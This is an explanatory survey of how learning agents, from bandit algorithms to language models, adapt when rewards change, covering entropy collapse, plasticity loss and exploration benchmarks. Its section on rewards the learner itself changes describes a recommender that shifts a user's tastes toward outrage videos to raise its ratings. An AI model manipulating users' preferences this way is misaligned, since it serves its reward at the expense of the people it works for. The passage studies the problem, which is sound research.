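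One cause was the memory of past experience that these systems train on. If the memory keeps everything, the model learns from old data that the goal gives a reward of 4 and from new data that it gives 1. If the memory discards the oldest data first, it fills up with experience from the small area in phase 2, and the network forgets the rest of the environment.

In *Replay Buffer with Local Forgetting*, Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues (2023) deleted old data only near new observations. With this change, PlaNet, DreamerV2 and a deep version of Dyna all adapted effectively to local changes in reward. The earlier failures were therefore not inherent to deep model-based learning. After a local change, it is better to discard old data from the affected area than to discard data by age, which is how discounting and sliding windows work.

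### The cost of keeping values current

Even a learner with a perfect model has to recompute its values. The corridor needed 19 computations, one for each cell, but many problems have an enormous number of states. *The complexity of non-stationary reinforcement learning* (Papadimitriou and Peng, 2023) examines whether an algorithm could avoid most of this work.

They considered a process with S states, A actions and episodes of H steps. Someone repeatedly changes a single state-action pair, and after each change the algorithm must estimate the value of the starting state to within a small error. It doesn't have to list the best action in every state. Updating such a list could take too long, as in the corridor, where one change can reverse all 19 best actions and writing down the new ones takes 19 steps.

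In the worst case, updating the old solution provably takes an average time per change that is nearly proportional to S × A × H, the product of the numbers of states, actions and steps. The proof depends on the Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis (SETH), which concerns the satisfiability of logical formulas. With a million states, ten actions and 100 steps, the product is a billion. The model has roughly S × A × H entries, so updating the solution would be hardly faster than starting again. The result holds even if each change only shifts probability from one next state to another.

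The proof starts from a problem with n sets B₁, …, Bₙ and n sets C₁, …, Cₙ, all drawn from a small pool of elements. The task is to tell whether some C lies within some B or every C has only a tiny overlap with every B. Abboud, Rubinstein and Williams (2017) showed in *Distributed PCP Theorems for Hardness of Approximation in P* that, under SETH, this takes about n² steps, roughly as long as comparing every pair.

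Papadimitriou and Peng built a decision process whose values do the comparing:

1. Each B becomes an action that leads to a random element of that set.
2. From there, the learner goes on to a reward if the element belongs to the current C, and otherwise gets nothing. The value of each action is then proportional to the share of its elements that are in C, and the value of the starting state reveals the largest overlap.
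3. To replace C₁ with C₂, it is enough to change where some of the elements lead. The pool is small, so this takes few changes. After the last of them, the algorithm gives the new value, and the process moves on to C₃.

After slightly more than n changes, the algorithm has in effect compared all n² pairs. If each change took far fewer than n steps, the algorithm would solve the set problem in far fewer than n² steps, which SETH rules out. Each B needs its own state-action pair, so n is comparable to the size of the process.

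The changes are so hard to handle because all n actions lead through the same few elements. A change at one element alters the value of every action that can lead to it.

In this simple version, the difference between the two cases may be too small for a rough estimate to detect. If each B is ten times as large as each C, even a fully contained C gives only a 10% chance of reward. Papadimitriou and Peng therefore stack layers so that a learner that misses can try again. With ten layers, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65%. If the overlap is a hundred times smaller, that chance is only 1%. A success is worth H/2, so the two values are about 0.33H and 0.005H, which even a rough estimate can distinguish.

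### Adding an action

Keeping values current is much easier if the only changes are new actions. A new action can't lower the value of any state, because the learner can ignore it. In the hard example above, by contrast, values can rise and fall every time a new C replaces the old one.

Papadimitriou and Peng's algorithm for added actions starts all values at 0 and passes on an increase only if it exceeds ε/(4H), where ε is the permitted error. No value can exceed H, so each changes at most 4H²/ε times, however many actions are added. For H = 10 and ε = 1, that is 400 times. The average time per added action is of order H⁵/ε³, up to logarithmic factors, and can depend on the number of states only through those factors.

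This bound is still large. With ε = 1, it is 100,000 for H = 10 and ten billion for H = 100, so when episodes are long, the algorithm is guaranteed to save time only in enormous problems. The algorithm also has to allow some error, because Papadimitriou and Peng showed that, under SETH, keeping the value almost exact after T additions takes nearly T steps per addition.

The algorithm is also given the new action's reward and can draw as many samples of the next state as it needs, about H³/ε² times a logarithmic factor. This is realistic if the designer has a simulator. Without one, the learner must reach the right state and then test the action itself.

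Suppose the designer adds a door with a reward of 100 to cell 19 of the corridor. If the learner has a model and the designer adds the door to it, 19 computations are enough to correct all the values. An ε-greedy learner that starts in cell 1 and isn't told about the door will almost never find it. The earlier results on new options measured the reward lost in testing them. In a decision process, the learner also loses reward while travelling to the new option.

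### The lower bound without SETH

SETH concerns k-SAT, the problem of deciding whether a logical formula can be made true when each clause contains at most k variables or their negations. A formula with n variables has 2ⁿ possible assignments. Under SETH, no algorithm does substantially better than trying them all when k is large. More precisely, for every ε > 0, there is a k for which k-SAT can't be solved in 2^((1−ε)n) steps. Under the weaker Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), 3-SAT needs at least 2^(εn) steps for some ε > 0.

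In October 2026, AI models at OpenAI and Anthropic disproved both hypotheses. The primary papers are OpenAI's *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is false* and Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) time algorithm for 3-SAT*, which names the model Claude as its author. As Root.cz reported, the proof checker Lean confirmed OpenAI's result with a slightly weaker time bound, which is still enough to refute ETH. Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026), in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, give the running time for any fixed k as

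2^(O(n · log log n / √(log n)))

The exponent grows more slowly than n, so for every ε the algorithm beats 2^(εn) once n is large enough. But the improvement is very gradual. With base-2 logarithms and a constant of 1, the exponent doesn't fall to n/2 until n reaches 2²⁵⁶. *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (2026) addresses how large a formula must be before the new method overtakes exhaustive search.

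The premise of Papadimitriou and Peng's lower bound therefore no longer holds, but this doesn't provide a fast way to update values. Their proof shows how to turn a fast update method into a fast algorithm for k-SAT, not how to turn a fast k-SAT algorithm into an update method. Whether fast updates are possible is an open question again.

A weaker assumption could probably replace SETH. The proof uses SETH only to show that the set problem is hard, which there may be other reasons to believe. Chen and Williams (2018), in *An Equivalence Class for Orthogonal Vectors*, showed that the largest overlap can be estimated to within a factor of 100 in substantially less than n² steps if and only if the orthogonal vectors problem can be solved in substantially less than n² steps. That problem is to decide whether, among n lists of zeros and ones, two never have a 1 in the same position. According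 to the orthogonal vectors conjecture, no algorithm can solve it in n^(2−ε) steps, for any fixed ε > 0, once the length of the lists is a large enough multiple of log n.

SETH implies this conjecture, but the conjecture can be true even though SETH is false. Chukhin (2026) notes in *Exhaustive Search Is Hard to Beat in Constant Depth* that the conjecture remains open and that the new satisfiability algorithms aren't known to refute it.

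Using the conjecture would require a few changes to the decision process. Chen and Williams's result concerns the size of the largest overlap, not full containment, so the number of layers would have to match the overlap being looked for, and one would have to test each possible size in turn. The B sets must also be equally large, so one could pad them with dummy elements that never lead to a reward. A factor of 100 is enough, because the final step of Papadimitriou and Peng's proof needs only a factor of 50. These changes look routine, but Papadimitriou and Peng state their theorem only under SETH, so the version based on orthogonal vectors is a plausible inference, not an established result.

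Some surviving hypotheses would not be enough. The Satisfiability Hypothesis of 1990 rules out algorithms that take 2^(L^(1−ε)) steps on a formula of length L, and Brunner and colleagues show that many lower bounds based on ETH remain almost unchanged under it. But the reduction from k-SAT to the set problem creates about 2^(n/2) sets. For large formulas of length proportional to n, just reading these sets takes longer than the running time that the hypothesis excludes, so it doesn't imply that comparing them is slow.

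There is some evidence for the orthogonal vectors conjecture. Chukhin proved a version of it for constant-depth circuits, a restricted model of computation in which exhaustive search is nearly optimal. Researchers also continue to rely on it, for example in *The Power of Bidegeneracy for Hypergraph Data Structures* (2026). However, another core conjecture in the field, about finding three numbers that sum to zero, was disproved in the same month as SETH. Ryan Williams, a co-author of both results on overlapping sets, had long publicly doubted ETH and told AFP in an interview published by The Standard that he felt vindicated.

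### How a sliding window can mislead

Cheung, Simchi-Levi and Zhu (2019), in *Non-Stationary Reinforcement Learning*, found that estimating a decision process from a sliding window of recent data can cause a problem that doesn't arise in bandits.

In a decision process, the counterpart of an upper confidence bound is a set of models. The learner considers all models that fit its recent data reasonably well, picks the one that allows the most reward, and follows the best policy for that model. How well this works depends on the diameter of the process. The diameter is the expected number of steps needed to travel between the two states that are hardest to connect, using the fastest route. If it is large, a wrong estimate can lose the learner a lot of reward, because getting back from the wrong state may take a long time.

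Suppose there are two states, X and Y. In state X, action a at first leads to Y and action b keeps the learner in X. Later the two actions swap effects, so at any time one of them leads to Y. But suppose the window contains only tries of b from before the swap and tries of a from after it. The learner stayed in X in all of these tries, so its data suggest that Y can't be reached from X, which was never true.

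More data of this kind makes the problem worse. After n tries of each action, the highest plausible probability of moving to Y is of order 1/√n. Even in the most favorable model, reaching Y then takes about √n steps, or about 100 after 10,000 tries.

Cheung and colleagues address this with confidence widening, which enlarges the set of plausible models by a fixed margin η. In the example, the set then always includes models in which the learner moves from X to Y with a probability of at least η/2. For η = 0.1, getting from X to Y takes at most 20 steps on average in the most favorable model, however many misleading observations the window contains.

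A wider set also makes the learner more optimistic, so it may pursue rewards that don't exist. The margin therefore has to suit the amount of change. If the next-state probabilities drift by less than η within the window, the widened set still includes probabilities that were actually in effect, which have a limited diameter. Larger drifts can happen only a limited number of times because each uses up part of the variation budget.

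With this method, dynamic regret is at most of order

D · (B_r + B_p)^(1/4) · S^(2/3) · A^(1/2) · T^(3/4)

up to logarithmic factors. D is the largest diameter at any time, and B_r and B_p are now variation budgets for the whole run of T steps. A second algorithm achieves the same order without knowing the budgets. The comparison here is with the best long-run average reward that the process in force at each step would allow if it never changed again.

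Widening is unnecessary if, for any two states, some action always has at least a certain minimum chance of leading from one to the other. Neither action in the example meets this condition, because each keeps the learner in X for part of the time. Cheung and colleagues show that the condition holds in an inventory problem under mild assumptions about demand.

### Restarts that keep some knowledge

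RestartQ-UCB, by Mao and colleagues, restarts on a schedule and stores Q-values instead of a model. After each restart it sets every value to the highest total reward possible from that step on, and between restarts it can only lower the values as it learns. If an action improves and its stored value is now too low, the learner can't raise that value until the next restart. RestartQ-UCB has dynamic regret of order T^(2/3), compared with T^(3/4) for Cheung and colleagues' method, but it assumes the process runs in episodes of fixed length.

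Nonaka, Ambrozak and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Restarts in Non-Stationary Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, propose three alternatives to erasing everything on a timetable.

A partial restart raises each value only by the largest amount that the optimal value could have changed. In an episode of 100 steps with rewards of up to 1, a full restart sets the values for the first step to 100. If the learned value is 5 and the optimal value could have changed by at most 2, a partial restart sets it to 7, so the learner has much less to unlearn. The designer has to know the variation budgets to calculate this maximum change.

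An adaptive restart happens when the learner expects to gain from it. The learner measures its reward over windows of fixed length, each about as long as it originally needed to learn. It restarts if

r_C · n < r_L + r_B · (n − 1)

where n is the number of windows left, r_C the reward in the current window, r_L the reward in the window when it was first learning, and r_B the best reward in any window so far. If these rewards are 60, 20 and 100, a restart pays off when more than two windows remain.

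A selective restart adjusts only the values on the path to an unexpected result. In tests, the new methods reduced dynamic regret by up to 74% in randomly generated environments and by up to 91% in an environment designed to be hard to explore. In one run in the hard-to-explore environment, a learner with partial and adaptive restarts collected nearly twice as much reward as one that restarted fully on a schedule.

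The adaptive rule can miss improvements elsewhere because it responds only to a fall in the learner's own reward. In the corridor, a learner that keeps collecting 10 at the left exit has a current reward equal to its best reward so far. The condition then reduces to r_B < r_L, which is false if the learner has done better since it finished learning. In that case it would never restart, even though the right exit now gives 100. Restarting on a timetable would at least make it explore again.

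### Rewards that the learner itself changes

All these methods assume that the environment changes in the same way whatever the learner does. Cheung and colleagues state explicitly that their rewards and probabilities vary independently of the policy. But if the reward reflects what a person likes, the learner's actions may change it.

Suppose a recommendation system shows a user one type of video each day for 100 days. The user initially rates news 5 and outrage videos 3. After ten days of outrage videos, the user's taste changes permanently, to 9 for outrage videos and 1 for news. Which policy is better depends on whether we judge it by the user's initial ratings or the later ones.

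| Ratings used | News every day | Outrage every day |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The user's taste at the start | 500 | 300 |
| The user's taste on each day | 500 | 840 |
| The user's taste at the end | 500 | 900 |

Mathematically, we can treat the user's taste as part of the state. The process is then an ordinary stationary MDP in which each day's reward depends on the user's taste that day. The convergence theorems apply, and a learner that explores enough will come to prefer outrage videos. That policy is best according to the ratings the learner receives, but the user would have objected to it at the start.

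Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) study decision processes of this kind in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. They argue that standard alignment methods, which assume fixed preferences, can implicitly reward an AI system for influencing users in ways the users may not want.

Judging everything by the user's initial taste would prevent this, but it would also rule out welcome changes. A student who dislikes practice exercises at first may later be glad to have done them, but a tutoring system that used this standard would never assign any. Judging by the user's final taste instead would let the system earn a high rating by making the user easy to please.

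A shorter planning horizon sometimes helps. A system that considers only the current day would show news, because 5 is more than 3, and the user's taste would never shift. But it would also fail to plan for benefits that take time, and it could still influence the user if doing so increased that day's reward.

A more cautious approach is to accept a policy only if it does at least as well as some default when judged by each taste the user might come to have. If the default is to show news every day, this rules out the outrage videos, since they do worse when judged by the user's initial taste. It would also rule out the student's exercises if the default is to assign none. Carroll and colleagues compared eight definitions of what the system should aim for and found that each either risks undesirable influence or is too cautious.

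## Do neural-network agents relearn after a change?

Most of the learners described so far keep a separate estimate for each option or state. A neural network instead computes its choices from thousands to billions of shared weights, which training adjusts. After a change, such an agent can fail to relearn for two different reasons. Its policy may have become nearly deterministic, so it almost never tries the behavior that would now be better. Or it may suffer from plasticity loss, in which long training makes the network worse at learning from new data, even when there is plenty of it.

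Many language-model agents have weights that stay fixed after training, so they can adapt to a change only through their context, the text they receive as input when they choose.

### How a nearly certain policy slows learning

A network that chooses among separate options usually has a softmax policy. Like the gradient bandit described earlier, it gives each option a score θ(a) and picks that option with probability π(a) proportional to exp(θ(a)).

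Let r(a) be the mean reward of option a, and let J = Σ_b π(b)r(b) be the expected reward of the whole policy. Policy-gradient training moves each score in the direction that increases J. Raising θ(a) increases option a's own probability at the rate π(a)(1 − π(a)) and lowers the probability of every other option b at the rate π(a)π(b). Adding up the effects on J gives

∂J/∂θ(a) = π(a)(1 − π(a))r(a) − Σ_{b≠a} π(a)π(b)r(b) = π(a) · [r(a) − J]

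The term in brackets is the option's advantage, which is its reward minus the policy's average reward. The expected update is this advantage multiplied by the option's current probability. If that probability is one in a million, the expected update is a millionth of the advantage.

*On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* (2019) shows that in a Markov decision process, the update also depends on how often the agent visits the state. If the agent rarely takes a good action and rarely reaches the state where that action is available, both factors make the update smaller. *Softmax Policy Gradient Methods Can Take Exponential Time to Converge* (2021) constructs a chain of states in which the best action in each state keeps losing probability until the agent has nearly mastered an earlier state, so the learning time grows at least geometrically along the chain.

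The update is small because the agent rarely samples the option. Suppose the agent trains on 16,000 samples per step, all from the same situation. An option with a one-in-a-million probability has about a 1.6% chance of appearing in a given step, so the agent first samples it after about 63 steps on average. In language-model training, the samples usually cover many prompts. If only 16 of the 16,000 samples answer the prompt where the option is useful, the average wait is 62,500 steps.

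The first draw is only the beginning. Suppose there are two options, the learning rate is 0.1, and the rare option's reward is higher by 1. If the policy follows the expected update, it needs this long to reach even odds:

| Starting probability of the better option | Steps until it reaches 50% |
| --- | --- |
| 1 in 100 | about 540 |
| 1 in 1,000 | about 5,100 |
| 1 in 10,000 | about 50,000 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | about 5 million |

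By the same equation, an option that is worse by 1 takes 5 million steps to fall from 50% to one in a million. If the two options then swap rewards, the policy takes another 5 million steps to return to even odds. The ε-greedy learner with plain averages had the same delay because of belief inertia. A softmax policy keeps no record of old rewards, but it also relearns slowly because it almost never picks the option that is now better.

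Delays this long are compatible with Mei and colleagues' convergence proof for the gradient bandit, because the proof doesn't limit how long convergence takes. In a real network, the delay can also be shorter or longer than in the table, because options share weights and what the network learns in one situation can change an option's probability in another.

In *An Alternate Policy Gradient Estimator for Softmax Policies*, Garg, Tosatto and colleagues (2021) tested a way to help agents move away from a favored option sooner. The ordinary update multiplies the change in the chosen option's score by 1 − π(a), where π(a) is the probability of choosing that option, so the score barely changes when the agent already picks the option almost every time. Their version drops this factor and changes the score by the full difference between the reward and the reward the agent expected. If that expectation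 is accurate, both versions change the scores by the same amount on average. But with their version, random noise in the rewards moves the favored option's score up and down enough that the agent eventually tries something else.

In one test by Garg and colleagues, three options had mean rewards of 0, 0 and 1, and the policy began with a 0.005% chance of picking the best one. With the ordinary update, the policy learned nothing in 1,000 steps, while with the new update it learned to pick the best option. When the researchers removed the noise from the rewards, the policy did not learn to pick the best option with either update.

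They also tested a real change by swapping the left and right controls partway through Mountain Car, a standard task in which an agent drives an underpowered car out of a valley. The swap came after 100,000 of 200,000 steps. With the settings that had worked best before the swap, the agent with the new update recovered but the ordinary agent did not. The difference was smaller in a second task, Acrobot. The new update helped because the agent's rewards fell after the swap while it still expected the old ones. Every action then earned less than expected, so the agent lowered the score of whatever it did and became less certain.

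Like the adaptive restarts described earlier, this mechanism works only when reward falls. If another option improves instead, only noise can move the agent away from the option it already prefers.

### Falling entropy in language models

The usual measure of how certain a policy is, is its entropy:

H = −Σ_a π(a) ln π(a)

With two equally likely options, the entropy H is 0.69. If one has a probability of 99%, H is 0.056, and if the policy is certain, H is 0. For a language model, each option is a possible next token (a word or part of one), and researchers average the entropy over all tokens in its answers.

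Developers now often train language models by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program checks answers to math or coding problems. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models* that entropy drops sharply early in such training unless developers intervene. The experiments covered three training algorithms and 11 open models from four families, according to a June 2025 summary of the paper. In the first 200 steps, about a twelfth of the training, entropy fell by 73% and the models made 76% of their eventual improvement.

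Cui and colleagues fitted the relation between entropy and test performance R with a simple formula:

R = −a · e^H + b

The constants a and b depend on the model and the data. As entropy approaches zero, performance approaches a ceiling of b − a. A fit to the first 36 steps predicted performance over the next 200 with a typical error of about 1%.

Entropy falls when the tokens that are already likely also tend to have higher advantages. Suppose a model writes one solution 90% of the time and another 10%. If the common solution is right, training makes it even more common, and entropy falls. If the rare one is right, training evens out the probabilities at first, and entropy rises. In practice, models get most of their reward from solutions they already produce often.

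Cui and colleagues proposed two remedies that target the small share of tokens contributing most to this effect. Clip-Cov leaves some of these tokens out of the update, and KL-Cov penalizes large changes to their probabilities. The table shows average scores on seven mathematics benchmarks, as reported in *Recipe* (2025), the paper's page in the documentation for the verl training library.

| Training method | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-32B |
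| --- | --- | --- |
| GRPO | 38.6 | 45.8 |
| GRPO with "clip-higher" | 38.8 | 47.2 |
| GRPO with Clip-Cov | 40.4 | 50.3 |
| GRPO with KL-Cov | 40.6 | 52.2 |

GRPO is a common algorithm that samples a group of answers to the same question and reinforces those that score above the group's average. It also limits how much training can change a token's probability before the model draws new samples, typically to 20% in either direction. A token with a probability of 1% can rise only to about 1.2%, while the upper limit has no effect on a token at 90%. Clip-higher raises the upper limit, for example to 28%, which lets the probability of rare tokens increase more.

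### Is low entropy the cause?

Later work confirmed that entropy collapses but cast doubt on the idea that models must lose entropy to improve. In *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with an entropy bonus that switched on whenever entropy fell below its initial level. Entropy then fluctuated around that level, and accuracy on a mathematics competition kept rising. Accuracy ended higher than in a run without the bonus, where entropy collapsed and accuracy soon leveled off.

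Jin and colleagues also found that entropy is a poor predictor of performance. During training on mathematics, its correlation with the average score was −0.89 on a coding benchmark, 0.63 on a test of following instructions and 0.05 on the 2025 competition. Entropy fell faster when the training problems were less diverse.

More entropy isn't always better. *Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR* (2025) reports worse performance when entropy collapsed, and also when it grew too large, because a very random model seldom produces a solution worth reinforcing. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) notes that one group improved performance by minimizing entropy, and asks whether entropy has any direct causal effect on performance.

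Papers from 2026 mostly study why entropy falls and how to stop it. *Understanding and Preventing Entropy Collapse in RLVR with On-Policy Entropy Flow Optimization* (2026) found that collapse is common under GRPO and that updates that lower entropy consistently outweigh those that raise it. *STARE* (2026) reports that sampling answers at a higher temperature, which makes token choice more random, only delays the collapse. *A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms* (2026) proposes another cause, variance that accumulates over long training.

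GRPO can lose its learning signal once answers become too similar. If every answer in a group earns the same reward, none is better than average, and the group produces no update. For example, a model that solves a problem with probability p will fail on all eight answers in a group with probability (1 − p)⁸, which is above one half when p is below 8.3%. *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR* (2026) describes how this can become a cycle, in which low entropy leads to uniform rewards and the model then stops improving. The collapse was worse in models that had spent longer on supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers.

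The problem still occurs in recent training runs. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a search agent whose entropy fell from 0.188 to 0.070 in 250 steps. If every choice were between two tokens, the split would go from about 95:5 to 99:1.

*Long-MDR* (2026), on training agents for long research tasks, distinguishes this kind of collapse from healthy convergence. Its developers intervene only if entropy keeps falling after reward has stopped rising. They then return to a copy of the model saved before the collapse and continue training with a stronger entropy bonus and a lower learning rate, which resembles a restart that keeps some knowledge. The test isn't conclusive, because reward also stops rising when a model has found the best answers.

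Nearly all of these experiments kept the rule for rewarding answers fixed. They are good evidence that models quickly stop trying alternatives, but they don't measure how long a model takes to relearn when the rule changes. The softmax equation suggests that relearning would take longer the further entropy has fallen.

### When the network itself learns less

An agent may try the better option often and still fail to learn from it. Three experiments established that this happens in neural networks.

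Nikishin, Schwarzer and colleagues (2022), in *The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, studied agents that train too much on their early experience. One agent, which controlled a simulated four-legged robot, collected 100 steps of experience, made 100,000 updates on them and then continued normally, but it never recovered. In a related test, an agent that made too many updates per step also failed, but a fresh agent learned quickly from the experience the failed agent had collected. This showed that the problem was in the network, not the data. Nikishin and colleagues improved performance on Atari games and robot control by resetting part or all of the network at regular intervals while keeping the stored experience.

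In *Loss of Plasticity in Continual Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Abbas, Zhao and colleagues (2023) had agents cycle through a series of Atari games. Some experiments lasted 50 days and 2 billion interactions. As the agents cycled, they lost the ability to learn good policies, even for games they had played well before. Fewer and fewer of the network's units were active, and its updates became smaller.

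The best-known demonstration is *Loss of Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (*Nature*, 2024). Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues trained networks on a long sequence of tasks, each requiring them to tell two kinds of ImageNet pictures apart. Accuracy fell from as high as 89% on an early task to 77% on the 2,000th, about what a network with no hidden layers achieves. Every task was new and about equally hard, so neither forgetting nor harder tasks can explain the decline. They also used a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm to train a simulated ant-like robot to walk while the floor's friction kept changing, and its performance got worse and worse.

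### Proposed causes and remedies

Researchers have several explanations for plasticity loss.

Some units stop working. A ReLU, a common type of unit, outputs its input if the input is positive and 0 otherwise. If the input becomes negative for all data, the output is always 0, and small changes to the unit's incoming weights don't affect it. Training then stops changing those weights, so the unit can stay inactive indefinitely.

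Another explanation is that weights grow during training. An update of 0.001 changes a weight of 0.01 by 10% but a weight of 1 by only 0.1%. In networks that rescale each layer's output, an update's effect depends on this relative change, so learning slows as the weights grow.

The network's internal signals may also lose rank, meaning they vary in fewer independent directions. If 500 units always rise and fall together, they give later layers no more information than one unit would. A related proposal concerns curvature, or how the slope of the error changes as the weights move. If the error becomes flat in most directions, training has few ways left to improve the network.

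The remedies follow from these explanations. Weight decay, a form of regularization, pulls all weights toward zero at every update. Abbas and colleagues replaced the ReLU with a version that passes on both the positive and the negative part of its input, so at least one of the two outputs stays active. Continual backpropagation, developed by Dohare and colleagues, tracks how useful each unit is and regularly replaces a few of the least useful units with new random ones. A new unit doesn't affect later layers at first, so the replacement itself doesn't disrupt what the network has learned.

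A full reset is the most reliable way to restore an agent's ability to learn, but the agent then has to relearn everything from its stored experience. Resetting the last layer of a policy network also makes the agent's choices nearly random again, so any improvement afterward could come from better learning or from more exploration.

### Plasticity loss in language models

Until recently, most evidence came from small networks and artificial tasks. In *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026) trained models with 5 million to 314 million parameters (weights), excluding those that represent the vocabulary. The models learned eight languages in turn, reading 5 billion tokens of each, and repeated this cycle up to 48 times. After each cycle, the researchers trained a temporary copy of the model on Vietnamese, which was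 not among the eight, and measured how quickly it learned.

At first, experience with other languages generally helped. Eventually, all the models became slower at learning Vietnamese, the smallest ones right after the first cycle and the larger ones much later. The number of 5-billion-token blocks before the decline began was approximately

T = 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ · P^0.83

where P is the number of parameters. Doubling the size of a model thus delays the decline by a factor of about 1.8. For a model with a billion parameters, the formula predicts a decline after about 1.8 trillion tokens. This agrees roughly with an earlier finding by Springer and colleagues (2025) that models of this size responded worse to fine-tuning once they had trained on more than about 2 trillion tokens.

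The formula gives about 80 trillion tokens for 100 billion parameters, but this extrapolates to models 300 times larger than any in the experiment. The measured effects were also fairly small and often hard to separate from differences in how much each language helps with Vietnamese.

Three of the smaller models also declined without abrupt changes, when they trained on a constant mixture of the eight languages. After 475 billion tokens, the one with 27 million parameters was worse at learning Vietnamese than it had been at the first test. When the languages alternated, this happened after 320 billion tokens. A network can therefore lose plasticity in a stationary environment and be poorly prepared for the first change.

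The experiment did not settle why the models lost plasticity. In the 53-million-parameter model, over 95% of the units in one layer became almost inactive. But the 12-million-parameter model lost more plasticity, and its share of inactive units did not increase after the fifth cycle. Average weight size didn't consistently match the loss of plasticity either. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues point to stronger weight decay as a possible remedy, citing Han and colleagues (2026), who found that it preserves plasticity but makes the model slightly worse at its original training task.

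### Adapting through context

Once a language model's weights are fixed, softmax updates and plasticity loss no longer limit how it adapts. Its action probabilities depend on the text in its context, and one new sentence can make a very unlikely action almost certain. If a developer adds a tool and describes it in the prompt, the agent can use it at once, whereas an ε-greedy learner has to wait until it happens to try the new option at random. The agent loses what it learned from the text once that text leaves its context, unless the agent or its developer saves the information.

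But this setup has no uncertainty bonus or fixed share of random picks to guarantee exploration, so the agent explores only as much as it learned to in training. Descriptions can also mislead the agent. *Semantic Bandits* (2026) found that the names of the options bias how language models explore, and that models with 8 billion parameters explored too little to be useful in the experiment.

A language model may reason correctly about which option to choose and then choose a different one. When *LLMs are Greedy Agents* (2025) tested Gemma2 27B on bandits, 87% of its written reasoning was correct. In those cases, only 21% of its choices followed the reasoning, while 58% went to the option that looked best among those it had already tried. Reinforcement learning on bandit problems reduced regret for the smaller 2B and 9B versions.

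The tendency to stick with early winners is clear in simple bandits with fixed rewards. *Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads* (Wang, Ward and Zhang, 2026) tested GPT-4.1, Gemini-2.5 and DeepSeek on two options over 100 rounds, with 200 runs per condition. When both options paid out 25% of the time, people split their choices about evenly. At the lowest sampling temperature, the models picked one option at least 80% of the time in 90–97% of runs. After a round without a reward, they switched only 3–9% of the time.

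When one option gave a reward 75% of the time and the other 25%, the models picked the better one in 95–98% of rounds at the same temperature. They seldom checked the other option again, so they could easily have missed an improvement. More random sampling was a poor substitute for deliberate exploration, and at the highest temperature Gemini-2.5's average reward fell from 74 to 50. All the models had to answer with a single token, so the results don't show what they would do with time to reason.

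Stronger models also explored too little in larger search problems. *Failing to Explore* (JafariRaviz, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) compared the GPT-5 family and other models with search rules a few lines long. In one task, the model explores a tree whose misleading branches give high rewards early but then hardly improve, while the good branches start low and keep rising. With 36 queries, GPT-5 averaged a reward of 0.58 out of 1, and a simple rule averaged 0.94. GPT-5 came closer when searching for the highest point of a hidden curve, with 0.85 against 0.94 for a simple rule. Splitting the queries among several independent runs improved the results, even though the researchers proved that an ideal searcher would gain nothing from splitting them in these tasks.

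### Language models when rewards change

Neural-network agents adapted poorly in early tests with changing rewards. In *Reflection-Bench* (2024), the rewarding option in a two-option bandit switched in a regular pattern, and every model tested kept making the same mistakes through all 20 blocks. *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (2025) examined Centaur, a language model fine-tuned to imitate people in psychology experiments. One option paid out 80% of the time and the other 20%. After 50 rounds the better option lost its advantage, and in some runs Centaur showed no sign of adapting.

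In *Comparing Exploration-Exploitation Strategies of LLMs and Humans*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested choices among four options whose mean rewards drifted gradually. The means started at 20, 40, 60 and 80, and each then moved randomly while being drawn back toward 50. On average, an option lost half its distance from 50 in about 42 rounds, so an early winner seldom stayed far ahead for long. The study compared 31 people with GPT-4o-mini, o3-mini, Gemini Flash 2.0 and 2.5, and DeepSeek V3 and R1 over 300 rounds.

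When rewards drifted, people had lower regret than both the language models and standard algorithms such as UCB. Zhang and colleagues fitted each participant's choices with a formula that includes a bonus for options whose current value is uncertain. In a separate bandit with fixed rewards, some models with reasoning turned on gave uncertain options a bonus at least as large as people did. With drifting rewards, reasoning increased the bonus for most models, but not enough for effective exploration. Reasoning still reduced regret considerably, and in some cases models came close to people.

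A model that explores can still miss a simple pattern. In one run from *LatentGym* (2026), Gemini had to find the best of five buttons in each of ten tasks, and the best button alternated between red and purple. Gemini spent 24 to 28 turns on every task, apparently assumed that red was usually best, and scored 0 in four of the ten. This is a single run, and GPT-4o, an older model, scored about twice as much in the same setting.

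*AdaExploreBench* (Wang, Lai and colleagues, October 2026), the most recent and most detailed test, gave eight models a series of decisions in simulated settings such as finance and healthcare. A hidden rule determined which of four actions was best. Before each batch of decisions, the models could test as many invented cases as they liked. At some point, without notice, one factor in the rule was replaced by another, and a third began to have the opposite effect. Random choices score 0 and perfect ones score 100.

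| Model | Score | Share of the rule change identified |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini-3.8-Flash | 67 | 64% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 62 | 48% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 53 | 45% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 38 | 26% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 35 | 10% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 21 | 10% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 12 | 14% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8 | 6% |

Six models had learned enough before the change for it to lower their scores, which fell by 27 points on average in the first batch afterwards. Any learner would lose points in that batch, since the change was unannounced, but all six were still 7 to 19 points below their earlier level in the last two batches. So current models do track changes, but incompletely.

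When Wang, Lai and colleagues required the models to test more cases, the average number rose from 34 to 54 but scores fell by 2 points, so too little exploration was not the main problem. Scores rose by 9 points on average when the models could also look back at their earlier decisions and the results, which the standard test removes from their context. The models could learn from useful evidence but often chose uninformative cases when they had to collect it themselves.

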